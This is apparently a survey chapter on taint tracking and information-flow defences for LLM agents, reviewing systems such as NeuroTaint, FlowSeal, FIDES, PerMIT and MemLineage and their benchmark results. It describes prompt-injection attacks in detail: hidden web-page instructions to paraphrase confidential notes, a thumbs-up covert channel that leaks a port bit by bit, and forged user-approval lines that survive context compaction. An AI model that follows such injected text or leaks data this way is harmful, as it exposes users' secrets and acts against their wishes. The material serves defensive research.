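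Distributed Sentinel's developers tested it on 200 office scenarios of their own, of which 160 broke a company policy and 40 were legitimate. A keyword filter found 48% of the violations and raised no false alarms. It found half of the cases in which harmless-looking pieces of data added up to something sensitive. Distributed Sentinel, which uses source-based labels, found 96% of all violations and 95% of those aggregation cases. Its published precision and recall imply that it also blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate actions.

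The proof also assumes that the tokens are correct to begin with. To create them, a small language model reads each text and decides which company records it mentions. Wu and Gong attribute most of the violations that still got through to errors in this step. Later rewording can't remove the restrictions, but the system still has to recognise content once to assign them.

### How NeuroTaint looks for reworded text

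*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which combines a record of origins with content matching. NeuroTaint raises an alarm only if data from a source could have reached a sink and there is evidence that it did. Because it works offline, from a log of the finished run, it can show a developer which post leaked data and where that data came from, but it can't stop the post.

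The record of origins is a graph. Each node is a tool call, stored with its arguments and taint labels, and each edge shows that labelled data passed from one call to another. For every sink in the log, the graph supplies the pieces of source text that might have reached it. NeuroTaint then runs up to four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. During the run, NeuroTaint adds a unique random string, called a canary, to the result of a source tool. If the string turns up in the arguments of the sink, the agent has copied the text.
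2. It measures how much wording the source and the arguments have in common, as a share of the shorter text. A share of 15% counts as a match.
3. It compares the embeddings of the source and the arguments. A similarity of 0.60 counts as a match, or 0.85 if the text came from the agent's memory.
4. It splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group with the arguments. One hostile sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long page, so the third test may miss it.

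If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint tests for implicit flows by asking a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without the source.

Cai and colleagues give the example of a research assistant that reads a web page with a hidden instruction to paraphrase a confidential patient note in its report. The report then describes the patient's cancer and treatment without quoting the note. A label tracker can detect that web content preceded the report, but it would detect the same thing for any harmless report based on a web search. NeuroTaint connects this report to the note because the two have similar meanings.

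The tests would probably catch the quotation and the paraphrase in the earlier table. Base64 encoding would defeat all four tests, because it changes the canary along with the rest of the text. Cai and colleagues exclude some deliberate disguises, such as look-alike characters, from the attacks they consider.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark for this task, because they knew of no existing one that marked which sources reached which sinks. It has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from a source is supposed to reach or influence a sink, while in the other half the sink doesn't depend on the source, though both may appear. The agents used GPT-4.1-mini. Each scenario ran five times, and the majority verdict counted as the result.

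| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real flows that the system found. The next table covers the 130 scenarios with explicit flows within a single session. The other 70 have flows that are implicit or that pass between sessions or agents.

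| Kind of explicit flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copies a canary | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| The agent copies some of the wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Only fragments of a source document match | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| The agent rewords the text over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Borderline cases of rewording | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The source counts as trusted or has no label | 10 | 10 | 1 |
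| Total | 130 | 122 | 86 |

All eight of NeuroTaint's misses in this table involve rewording. Cai and colleagues explain that repeated paraphrase weakens the similarity until it falls below the threshold. NeuroTaint also has little advantage over FIDES on reworded flows, finding 37 of the 45 while FIDES finds 34.

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 scenarios without a flow, including all 14 in which the output shared a topic with the source without deriving from it. Such overlap is common in ordinary work, since an agent that reads about timeouts usually does so because it has to write about them. If half of the scenarios without a flow had been of this kind, precision would have fallen to about 65%.

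The choice of embedding threshold may also have made the result look better than it should. The paper states that "safe-control policies" used a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If "safe-control" refers to the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint was less likely to raise an alarm in the cases where an alarm counted as an error.

### What the comparison with FIDES measures

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to check labels rather than content, so it refuses any call whose labels break the policy, even if the arguments have nothing to do with the untrusted text in the context. TaintBench counts such refusals as false alarms, and FIDES had 106 of them. That number is a fair measure of how often a label rule stops harmless work, but not of whether FIDES enforces its policy correctly.

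The misses are harder to explain. The FIDES baseline missed six of the 15 copied canaries, although a tracker that uses a context label should never miss an exact copy of labelled text, because the label covers everything the model writes. The baseline also raised no alarm in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Cai and colleagues attribute the misses to rewording, delayed reuse and implicit influence, but none of these would explain missing an exact copy. They describe the baseline as checking for known paths between tools, so it probably didn't pass labels along as FIDES does.

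A program that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667. The baseline's F1 score of 0.522 is lower than that, so it is weak evidence about the system that Costa and colleagues built.

TaintBench also fits NeuroTaint's design closely. Some of its scenario groups, such as the copied canaries and the matching fragments, correspond directly to NeuroTaint's tests. Cai and colleagues took some care with the labels. Two of them independently reviewed all the scenario templates, and the team finalized the labels before comparing the systems. But on two benchmarks from other researchers, NeuroTaint had almost no lead. Its F1 scores on the two versions of InjecAgent were 0.994 and 1.000, against 0.993 and 0.999 for FIDES, and both systems scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks test whether an agent did something unsafe, which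 is easier to determine than where the data came from.

The recall figure is also difficult to apply to newer models. TaintBench labels each scenario by what should happen in it, regardless of what the agent does, so an expected flow that never takes place counts as one that NeuroTaint missed. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall dropped to 0.547, at least partly because the model refused to carry out some of the flows.

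NeuroTaint may be most useful for choosing which calls a reviewer should read. Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether the calls in the 203 scenarios NeuroTaint had flagged were unsafe. The model dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows.

### FlowSeal: conservative labels with a model as checker

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a study from September 2026, put a language model in a similar role before the data leaves. Their system, FlowSeal, protects a personal assistant that holds private records and also talks to outsiders, who may try to persuade it to reveal them. It works as follows:

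1. Before the agent starts, the owner or an automatic tool registers each sensitive record, with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. FlowSeal treats every registered record as tainted from the start, so it doesn't have to determine which ones influenced an output. A summary of several records gets the restrictions of all of them.
3. A program outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to recipients the owner trusts and refuses calls to those on a blacklist.
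4. For anyone else, it sends the proposed text to a checker, together with the records the recipient may not see. The checker is a separate model call that answers with one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.
5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for permission.

Shim and colleagues chose a language model as the checker because fixed patterns miss reworded text and embedding similarity is unreliable for short or restructured text. The checker never receives the conversation, so an outsider can't address it directly but can still influence the text it reads. In the running example, a hostile web page might get the agent to include in its post a sentence meant for the checker. The study excludes prompt injection, so it doesn't show how well FlowSeal would resist this attack.

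The tests included three new attacks that use no injected instructions. They make disclosure look like ordinary office work, so an assistant watching for requests for private information misses them. Against a defence that only instructs the model to verify consent, the attacks obtained 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items. (The paper's text gives 38.5% for the third attack, but its results table gives 43.8%.) Against FlowSeal, they obtained 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five prompt-based defences.

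Shim and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system, using the first of the three attacks:

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| The checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| The checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception of calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

The second row shows the effect of conservative labels alone. The system refuses everything because every record is tainted and every recipient is unknown, and the owners in this test ignored all requests for permission. Nearly all of FlowSeal's usefulness therefore comes from the checker. The leak rate in that row is still 1.3%, although the checker approved nothing, so differences of about one percentage point probably mean little here.

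FlowSeal did worse in another test, where the owners agreed to every request and the agent was supposed to pass the records on. With FlowSeal, the agent delivered only 32.7% of them, compared with 61% to 86% with the other defences, mainly because it asked for permission less often.

In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the checker cut leaks to zero, from 34.7% under an existing defence in which a model only gives advice. The test counted only sensitive facts that appeared word for word, so it didn't measure leaks through paraphrase, which Shim and colleagues name as the main reason the checker misses leaks. They also found that the checker sometimes blocks harmless messages that merely mention a record by name.

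### How far a checker can be trusted

Shim and colleagues prove that restricted data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The labels ensure that the check always takes place, but whether a paraphrase gets through depends on a language model's judgement. Siddiqui and colleagues' method is safer in this respect because the model writes the final answer without the restricted text, whereas FlowSeal releases any text that the checker wrongly judges safe.

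Rewriting after a refusal makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose the checker misses 5% of paraphrased leaks, and an agent tries ten different wordings. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, since a checker that detects one wording will often detect the next. Even so, it would be sensible to limit the number of attempts and then ask a person. Shim and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could spread one fact over several messages that each seem harmless when checked separately.

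FlowSeal added only about 1.7 cents and 37% more time to a run, partly because of the repeated attempts. The study didn't compare FlowSeal with a label tracker such as FIDES. In FIDES, a program outside the model checks the labels, so Shim and colleagues are mistaken when they argue that it leaves the enforcement of its policies to the model.

### When a summary stops being sensitive

Somebody has to define what counts as a leak, whether a person, a checker or a fixed rule decides each case. FlowSeal's checker is instructed to block any text derived from a protected record, even indirectly. Taken literally, this would stop the agent from reporting a timeout if the configuration file mentions the timeout setting. The checker presumably applies the rule less strictly, since agents could hardly have completed 72.4% of the harmless tasks otherwise. If so, the model determines which facts matter.

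A policy of the kind that Sabelfeld and Sands classify under *what* would be more precise than a label that covers the whole file, because the team could specify that only the password, the port and the connection limit are secret. A summary is then safe if changing those values wouldn't change it. A developer could test this by replacing them with invented values and asking the model for the summary again. Some differences would be due to chance, because models don't always produce the same text, but a summary that repeats the invented port clearly depends on it.

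Statistics are harder, because what they reveal depends on what the reader already knows. In the earlier table, the three databases accept 60 connections on average. An outsider who knows that the other two accept 70 each can work out the secret limit:

$$3 \times 60 - (70 + 70) = 40$$

Averages over larger groups can have the same problem. Suppose a company reports that its ten engineers earn 50,000 on average, and a month later that its eleven engineers earn 51,000. Anyone who knows that one person joined and that the other salaries stayed the same can calculate the new salary as 11 × 51,000 − 10 × 50,000 = 61,000. A rule that allowed averages over at least ten people would have approved both reports, and a checker that reads each report separately might have too. To catch this, the system would have to keep a record of what it had already released. Shim and colleagues mention an earlier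 system, Anosy, that does this by tracking what recipients have learned.

Combining data can also create a secret that none of the parts contained. A list of job titles and a list of home towns may both be public, but together they might identify the one patient in an anonymous medical report. The join rule can't express this, because the join of two public labels is public. Wu and Gong's published code has a separate rule that blocks certain combinations, such as salaries with personal details, from going to outsiders, but someone has to think of each dangerous combination beforehand.

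The team can decide once whether to publish a fixed statistic, such as the number of failed connections per day, and have ordinary code calculate it. But nobody knows in advance what a model will include in a free-text summary, so the summary should keep its label until someone approves that particular text, unless the model wrote it without access to the restricted data.

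## When data changes a decision without being copied

The paraphrase tests compare the text an agent sends with the text it has read, so they miss data that only affects whether the agent acts or which tool it calls. Two small cases show how these implicit flows can damage integrity and confidentiality.

In the first case, the developer asks the coding agent to read a web page about an error and then deal with issue 212 on the public tracker. According to the page, the latest release fixed the error, so the agent closes the issue. If the page had described the error as unsolved, the agent would have called a different tool to mark the issue as urgent. Either call would contain only the number 212, which the developer typed. Someone who wanted the team to ignore the error could have written the page.

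In the second case, the confidential configuration file contains the database's version number. The team is known to update outdated databases the same evening. The developer asks the agent to post "Maintenance tonight" on a public status page if the version is outdated. The message doesn't contain the version number, but anyone who knows the team's habit can infer that the database is outdated and perhaps open to attack until the evening.

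### How much an outsider learns

Suppose an outsider thinks the database is outdated with probability $p$, and the agent always follows the developer's rule. By checking the status page, the outsider learns on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit if $p$ is 0.5, which is the most that a single yes-or-no action can reveal on average. If $p$ is 0.1, the average is only 0.47 bits, but the two outcomes differ greatly. Silence, which the outsider expected, is worth 0.15 bits. The message is worth $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, because it turns a 10% suspicion into certainty. A limit of one bit per action can therefore sound safer than it is.

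An agent that makes mistakes reveals less. If $p$ is 0.5 and the agent does the wrong thing in 10% of cases, the outsider learns $1 - H(0.1)$, or about 0.53 bits. Repeating the test would gradually remove the remaining uncertainty, but it could never reveal more than one bit in total.

With $n$ yes-or-no actions there are $2^n$ possible patterns, so the outsider learns at most $n$ bits on average. A port number has 65,536 ($2^{16}$) possible values, so 16 actions are enough to reveal it. For example, a hostile page could instruct the agent to convert the port to 16 binary digits, match each digit to an old public issue, and add a thumbs-up where the digit is 1, which would reveal the port without any call containing it.

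The limit of $n$ bits assumes that the outsider sees only whether each action happened. The choice of tool and the timing can reveal more. If the agent may post one message in any of 60 minutes, or not at all, the 61 possible outcomes can carry 5.9 bits.

### Program-counter labels

Ordinary programs can leak data in the same way, and the standard remedy is to label the program's current position. A processor's program counter keeps track of which instruction comes next. When a program reaches an `if` statement whose condition depends on a secret, the tracking system adds the secret's label to a program-counter label. Everything the program writes inside either branch then gets that label too, even a constant. Once the branches meet again, the program-counter label returns to its earlier value, because the same instructions come next whichever branch the program took.

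If a branch condition is tainted, *oo7* (2018), a defence against the Spectre attacks on processors, taints every instruction that depends on the branch and every variable those instructions write. *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015) gets the same effect using ordinary data tracking. In its example, a program reads `x` from a tainted source, then sets its result to 0 if `x` is negative and 1 otherwise. The analysis inserts an artificial use of `x` beside each assignment, so the tracking taints the result.

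Methods that examine the branch that doesn't run can catch leaks that a monitor watching a single run may miss. Suppose a program sends a message if `x` is negative and does nothing otherwise. The monitor can label the message, but if `x` isn't negative, there is nothing to label, even though the absence of a message also reveals something about `x`.

An agent's software has few branches to examine. The surrounding program checks whether the model has requested a tool call, but the model makes the choice. Cai and colleagues point out that a model's "branching" happens invisibly inside its weights. The code has no instruction that compares the version number with a limit, and no point where the effect of such a comparison ends.

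The cautious solution is to assume that every decision depends on the whole context. In basic tracking, the context label already covers the choice of tool as well as the arguments, so it works like a program-counter label. But basic tracking has no branch end where the label could drop, so the label stays in force for the rest of the session, which is one way to explain label creep. CaMeL writes a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. That program has visible branches, which CaMeL's interpreter could label.

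### Two different guarantees in FIDES

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, handles the two cases differently. Its integrity rule allows a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. In the first case, the page was in the context when the agent chose to close the issue, so the rule blocks the call even though the number 212 is harmless. In *PerMIT*, a paper on protecting agents' memory, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) credit FIDES with noninterference for integrity, meaning that changing untrusted data cannot change what the agent does.

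This guarantee has an exception if a policy lets the planner act on yes-or-no answers from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues consider such answers unlikely to lead to a prompt injection, which is reasonable for attacks that need to deliver a new instruction. But if the question is whether the fault has been fixed, an attacker can get issue 212 closed by changing that one answer.

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues claim only a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It keeps the agent's course of action fixed and asks whether different secrets would change the public results. If $g$ is the effect of that course of action on stored data, the condition is

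$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

for any two states of the data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their secrets. An agent that copies the password into a post should fail this test, because a different password would give a different post. Noninterference is stricter because it also lets the agent choose a different course of action when the secrets change, and still requires the same public results.

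The maintenance message passes the test. The agent either reads the file and posts "Maintenance tonight", or reads the file and stops. The first sequence of actions would produce the same post even if the file contained a newer version, and the second never produces a post. Each sequence passes by itself, although an outsider can tell which one the agent took. The 16 thumbs-ups would pass for the same reason. Explicit secrecy also permits leaks through the order of tool calls, and its underlying model leaves out timing and the length of network packets.

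The paper's formula appears to be looser than FIDES's label check. The formula treats the conversation as part of the fixed course of action, so, read literally, it would allow an agent to copy a password from its context into a post. The label check would still catch this.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because noninterference would in effect forbid public actions after any private read. They describe explicit secrecy as a practical compromise, also adopted by web browsers and by TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones. They add that it stops most practical prompt injections when combined with rules about which actions are safe. This is plausible for an attack that copies a secret into a message. But only the integrity rule could stop the thumbs-up attack, and only if it covered thumbs-ups.

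Whether a system allows a message like "Maintenance tonight" also depends on how finely it labels the call. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel checks the integrity of the context and the permitted readers of the message, but not the confidentiality of the context. It therefore allows the agent to post a fixed text with its own public label, even if a secret determined whether to post. Copilot CLI instead attaches the context's label to the whole call, and arguments without their own label inherit it. With that labeling, the same policy would require the user's approval before the agent posts the text to outsiders if the context is confidential and untrusted.

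### Replacing a source with neutral text

One way to find out whether a page changed a decision is to take the page away. NeuroTaint, which audits finished runs, tries this when it finds no sign of copied or reworded data in a tool call:

1. It replaces the result from one suspected source with neutral text in the same format, such as "No relevant information found."
2. It gives a language model both versions of the history and asks whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments.
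3. If the answer is no, it reports an implicit flow, along with the model's own estimate of its confidence.

The test is called counterfactual because Cai and colleagues define implicit flow by how the agent would behave if the source were neutral. One of their examples describes asking the agent again, but the prompt they publish has a judge model predict the agent's behaviour, so the result depends on how accurate that prediction is.

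TaintBench contains 40 scenarios with implicit flows. NeuroTaint found 37 of them and the FIDES baseline found 17, although the baseline's result is weak evidence about FIDES itself. The scenarios are less varied than their number suggests, because they come from a common set of templates adapted to 20 agent frameworks, with an average of two scenarios per framework.

At least one published example of an implicit flow also copies data. A poisoned search result contains an instruction to send the agent's findings to an outside address before running any code, and the agent calls an upload tool with that address. The address appears in both the search result and the call, although Cai and colleagues write that such attacks leave no trace in the data at the sink. Closing issue 212 would be a harder test.

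The test also needs a call to examine. NeuroTaint can check whether the agent would have posted "Maintenance tonight" without the configuration file, but if the agent posts nothing, the test doesn't run and misses the information that the silence reveals.

Randomness makes cause and effect harder to establish. Suppose an agent closes the issue in half of its runs, whatever the page contains. If it closes the issue in one run, a single rerun without the page would leave the issue open half the time, and the page would wrongly seem responsible. A judge that only predicts the outcome avoids this error, but a yes-or-no answer cannot show that a page raised the probability from 40% to 60%. Detecting such a difference reliably would take roughly 100 runs with the page and 100 without it. TaintBench ran each scenario five times, and a developer auditing a real session usually has the log of only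 one run.

Redundant causes are easier for an attacker to exploit. If two pages both describe the fault as fixed, the agent would still close the issue if either one were replaced, so testing them one at a time makes both look harmless. Cai and colleagues discuss the opposite case, where the agent acts only because both sources are present, and NeuroTaint reports both. Testing every combination would quickly become impractical, since ten sources have 1,023 combinations. A developer could first replace all untrusted sources at once, which would show whether any of them mattered but not which ones.

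Cai and colleagues attribute the three missed cases to what they call causal ambiguity, where the source redirects the agent indirectly and leaves little stable evidence in the call. The choice of neutral text may also matter, because an agent that finds "no relevant information" may search again or ask the user, which it might not have done after reading an ordinary, harmless page. Even a correct result establishes only that the source influenced the agent, which is what the developer wanted if she asked the agent to follow the page's advice.

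In the experiments, the audit added only 0.25 seconds per unit of execution on average, and each question to the judge took an average of only 457 tokens in the cases for which Cai and colleagues had a record. But the judge has to read the agent's history, so that average implies the histories were very short. A session with 20 calls to check and 50 possible sources could require 1,000 questions. If the history were 50,000 tokens long, the judge would have to read 50 million tokens.

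### PerMIT: hiding the text from the model that decides

A system can withhold untrusted text from the model that makes the decisions, instead of testing afterwards whether the text influenced them. PerMIT does this for data in an agent's memory. It trusts only what the user has typed and values that someone has approved at a confirmation gate, which displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The main model receives a placeholder for everything else, and a quarantined model without tools searches the hidden text.

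Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. Action Integrity means that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is exactly what the user typed or exactly a value approved for that tool. Reasoning Integrity covers the model's choices. It compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that may contain completely different untrusted text:

$$DT(\rho_1) = DT(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Beh(\rho_1) = Beh(\rho_2)$$

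$DT$ is the record of everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and $Beh$ is everything the main model did. If two runs have the same $DT$, they must also have the same $Beh$.

The call that closes issue 212 meets the condition for Action Integrity, because the developer typed the number. But a tracker that checks only the arguments would fail Reasoning Integrity. One page would lead the agent to close the issue and another to mark it as urgent, and the tracker would have no reason to display anything at the gate in either case. Any system that labels data but not the decisions based on it would have the same problem, which a tracker can avoid by applying the context's label to every decision.

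PerMIT's guarantees assume that labels depend only on where data came from, that stored entries never change, and that the gate displays them faithfully. Reasoning Integrity also requires the two runs to start from matching states and have the same typed inputs, schedule and length, and matching random choices. Assuming matching random choices removes, in theory, the randomness that makes NeuroTaint's test difficult. The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked the core of both proofs for the single-user case.

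Jiang and colleagues tested the gate on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction that takes effect in a later session. They observed no successful attacks when the agent's own model or a small verifier made the decisions at the gate. The theorems hold even if those decisions are bad. If the developer approves a false claim that the fault has been fixed, the agent may act on it and close the issue.

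These theorems also don't protect a secret once the main model is allowed to read it. For example, after someone approves letting the model read the database's version number, that number can determine whether "Maintenance tonight" appears on the status page.

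## Labels in memory, summaries and later sessions

A check on a tool call works only if the label still exists when the check runs. Agents keep data in files, memory stores and summaries that outlast the original context, and a label can disappear while its data survives. This can happen in three ways:

- The session ends. FIDES, for example, keeps its labels only for the length of a run, but anything the agent has saved remains.
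- The agent saves a note. An ordinary text file has no place for a label, so only the words reach the disk.
- The context fills up and compaction begins. Some agents merge the user's messages and the tool results into one text, have a model summarise it, and continue from the summary.

A label that expires by design does so at a time or event that someone chose, ideally because the risk has fallen by then. A label can also be lost when a program closes or a context fills up, regardless of the risk. The text may even return with a more trusted label than it had before, for example when a stranger's words are later attributed to the user.

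### A saved note and a new session

Suppose that on Monday the coding agent saves a note about the database fault in the team's private repository. The note contains the connection settings, including the password, and the web page's advice to install a particular driver. Its correct label is "team, untrusted". On Tuesday the developer starts a new session, whose context begins as "everyone, trusted", and the agent reads the note. The label it gets depends on the software's rule for such files:

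| Rule | Label on Tuesday | What the checks no longer cover |
|---|---|---|
| The software saved the label with the note | team, untrusted | nothing |
| Files in private repositories are private and trusted, as in Microsoft's work with GitHub | team, trusted | the web page's influence |
| Unlabelled results are public and untrusted, as in Microsoft's Agent Framework | everyone, untrusted | the password |
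| The agent's own notes count as public and trusted | everyone, trusted | both |

Under the GitHub rule, the agent could install the driver on a stranger's advice, because the advice now counts as the team's own. Each rule is reasonable for the files its designers had in mind, but an agent's note can combine secrets with untrusted text.

### Compaction in nine coding agents

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested what happens to information about a text's origin when a coding agent compacts its context. Five of the nine open-source agents tested turn the conversation into one long text, with the speaker's role written before each message. They don't alter text in a tool result that imitates these role markers, so a web page can contain a line that looks like a user message in the merged text. The other four send the summarising model a structured list, in which the role is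 a separate field that a web page can't write to.

The planted text claimed that the user had already approved a command. Dabirsiaghi ran each agent's real summarising instructions and message format with three frontier models, five times each. A language model judged whether the summary presented the approval as the user's own.

| Agent | Format sent to the summarising model | Summaries that credited the approval to the user |
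|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | one text | 15 of 15 for each |
| OpenHands | one text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | one text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | separate roles | 0 of 15 for each |

The imitation role marker caused most of the effect. In a separate test with pi's instructions, the false approval entered the summary as the user's in 87% of cases with the marker and in 6% without it. Conversation length made no difference, up to about 908,000 tokens. Further compaction didn't remove the claim. In 54 chains of five successive summaries, a claim present in the first summary was still in the last.

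The agent may not act on the false memory. In staged tests with pi's summaries, a fresh agent ran the attacker's command in five of five trials after a conversation of about 26,000 tokens, but in only two of five after one of about 263,000. Genuine approval from the user gave the same results, so the lower rate in long conversations reflects general caution about the command rather than suspicion of the forgery.

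Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete attack on the real pi program. The agent read the attacker's installation guide, inspected the script it recommended and refused to run it. After compaction, the user asked only what came next. The agent then ran the script in three of six trials, compared with none of five in which the guide lacked the forged line. This count leaves out a sixth trial without the line, in which the agent had run the script before compaction. If the line had no effect, all three executions would occur in trials with the line about 12% of the time, so this test is weak evidence by itself, although its result is consistent with the staged tests.

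The agent's earlier refusal was the main obstacle for the attacker. When the conversation contained a thorough inspection and refusal, the agent ran the command in only one of 40 attacked trials, even though the false approval usually reached the summary. The successful attacks used a harmless script, and a version that tried to steal credentials never ran.

Dabirsiaghi's simplest remedy is to alter imitation role markers before merging the messages. Another is to check everything the summary attributes to the user against the user's real messages, which the program still has. This check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate statements, but those statements came from only four sessions, and no attacker had tried to evade the check. Adding a warning about injected instructions to the summarising prompt stopped only 13% to 25%.

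None of these agents tracked labels in the tests. A tracker that stores the context label outside the text and keeps it through compaction would still treat the summary as untrusted, whichever source the summary names. Separate roles can't replace this tracking, because a summary from Codex could still contain the password. The results are also evidence against one of Microsoft's suggestions for reducing label creep, letting labels decay at compaction, because the summary can preserve both the secret and the attacker's claim.

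### Memory that turns a stranger's text into a habit

An attacker doesn't always need to imitate a role marker. Many agents have a model condense what they have seen into short memories, and the model may rewrite a web page's suggestion as the user's usual way of working. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (July 2026), Xu, Xiao and colleagues tested this in two stages. In the first task, the agent read outside content and a model wrote memories from it. In the second, the agent retrieved those memories and could take a consequential action that the user hadn't requested.

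The models that wrote the memories were four sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion parameters), Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers also used records of earlier AgentDojo runs, including some by Llama 3.3 70B. These models are small or fairly old, so the attack rates may not apply to current ones.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, content filter | Legitimate actions allowed by the filter |
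|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases, Qwen2.5-14B | 93.3% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Websites in a sandbox, Mistral 7B | 90.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Records of AgentDojo runs | 100% | 51.8% | 77.3% |

The filter searched memories for things like web addresses and payment terms, so it also blocked ordinary purchases. Another filter looked for typical injection phrases. It did no better on the invented cases than having no defence, because the memory writer had already removed those phrases.

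Xu and colleagues also measured how often a memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or a confirmation. On the AgentDojo tasks, this laundering rate was between 95.8% and 100% for every memory writer. With Qwen2.5-3B it was 99.0%, although only 8.3% of attacks succeeded. A store can therefore be full of memories with false origins even when few attacks succeed, and an agent might act on those memories later, in a different task or with a model that follows instructions more readily.

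The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) is a defence that judges each memory by its source rather than its wording. The software records where each memory came from, and the memory writer can't change that record. When the agent proposes a tool call, PPMF finds the memories that support the call's arguments and bases its decision on the least trusted one. Outside content is enough to support reading, but opening a saved workflow needs support from the user's history. Sending, deleting, buying or changing a password needs a confirmation the user gave for the same target.

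In the main tests, PPMF blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate action. This result follows largely from the test design, because PPMF in effect requires a recorded confirmation for consequential actions, and the legitimate actions had one while the attacks did not. The comparison with methods that try to infer a memory's origin from its text is more informative. A strict version of these methods blocked every legitimate task, and a lenient version let 98.4% of attacks through. After the memory writer has rewritten the source text, the memory's wording no longer contains enough information to identify its origin.

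PPMF's main drawback is that it blocks some legitimate actions when provenance records are incomplete. With 20% of the records missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. False records are worse because they let attacks through. With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The check added about 0.15 milliseconds in one test. Xu and colleagues note that a confirmation could expire, which is safer than letting a restrictive label expire.

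### Summaries that pass a content check

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect without an injected instruction. They simulated pairs of online discussions among several agents. The two discussions in each pair differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. The other agents had neutral instructions and, in one version of the experiment, worked from a running summary of the discussion and the message they were answering.

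A standard classifier scored the summaries of the hostile discussions below its threshold for toxic text, but the agents that received them still wrote more toxic messages than the agents in the matching constructive discussions. The summaries had lost the insults but kept the sense of a confrontation. Some of the difference may come from the messages the agents were answering rather than the summaries.

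Cleaning the hostile text before summarising it greatly reduced the hidden effect, but cleaning only the finished summary could leave the effect in place. A hostile tone is not a secret or an attacker's command, but matching content to assign labels has the same limitation. A filter might find no trace of a web page in a saved note that still steers the agent towards what the page recommended, whereas a label based on the note's origin would remain attached.

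### MemLineage: a family tree for memories

MemLineage tries to keep a memory's origin attached to it however many times it is rewritten. Each memory entry records who wrote it, how far it can be trusted and which earlier entries were in the context at the time. The writer signs the entry cryptographically, so any later change can be detected. A signature alone wouldn't be enough, because the agent would validly sign a note that repeats an attacker's advice.

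The entries form a graph in which each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the earlier entry influenced the later one. Trust runs from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse. For an entry $c$ with parents $P_c$, the rule is

$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c}\; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot \mathrm{trust}(p)$$

The bracket equals 1 if the link is stronger than the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. An entry therefore inherits the worst level among its strongly linked parents. If Monday's note has a link of 0.8 to the web page and $\tau$ is 0.3, the note gets level 3. If the agent uses the note to write a checklist on Tuesday, and that link is also above 0.3, the checklist gets level 3 too.

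Unlike a decaying label, this label keeps its full strength along every strong link, however much time passes, but disappears completely at a weak one. If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, the entry counts as fully trusted. Ten hostile pages with a weight of 0.2 each would therefore not affect the entry's label, even if together they determined its text.

Long chains make the threshold harder to choose. In one test, the estimated weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewriting, so the fifth link had a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the label through the fourth link but lose it at the fifth. *MemLineage* (2026) recommends a threshold of at most 0.10 for five-link chains under these conditions.

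Before a sensitive tool call, MemLineage checks the memories that the call's arguments refer to. If any of those memories has an untrusted ancestor, the system can refuse the call, ask the user, or replace the suspect argument with a value from an authorised source, such as the payee on a trusted bill. Implicit flows may escape this check. For example, if a remembered web page persuades the agent to close issue 212, the call's only argument is a number that the developer typed, so the check may not connect the call to the web page.

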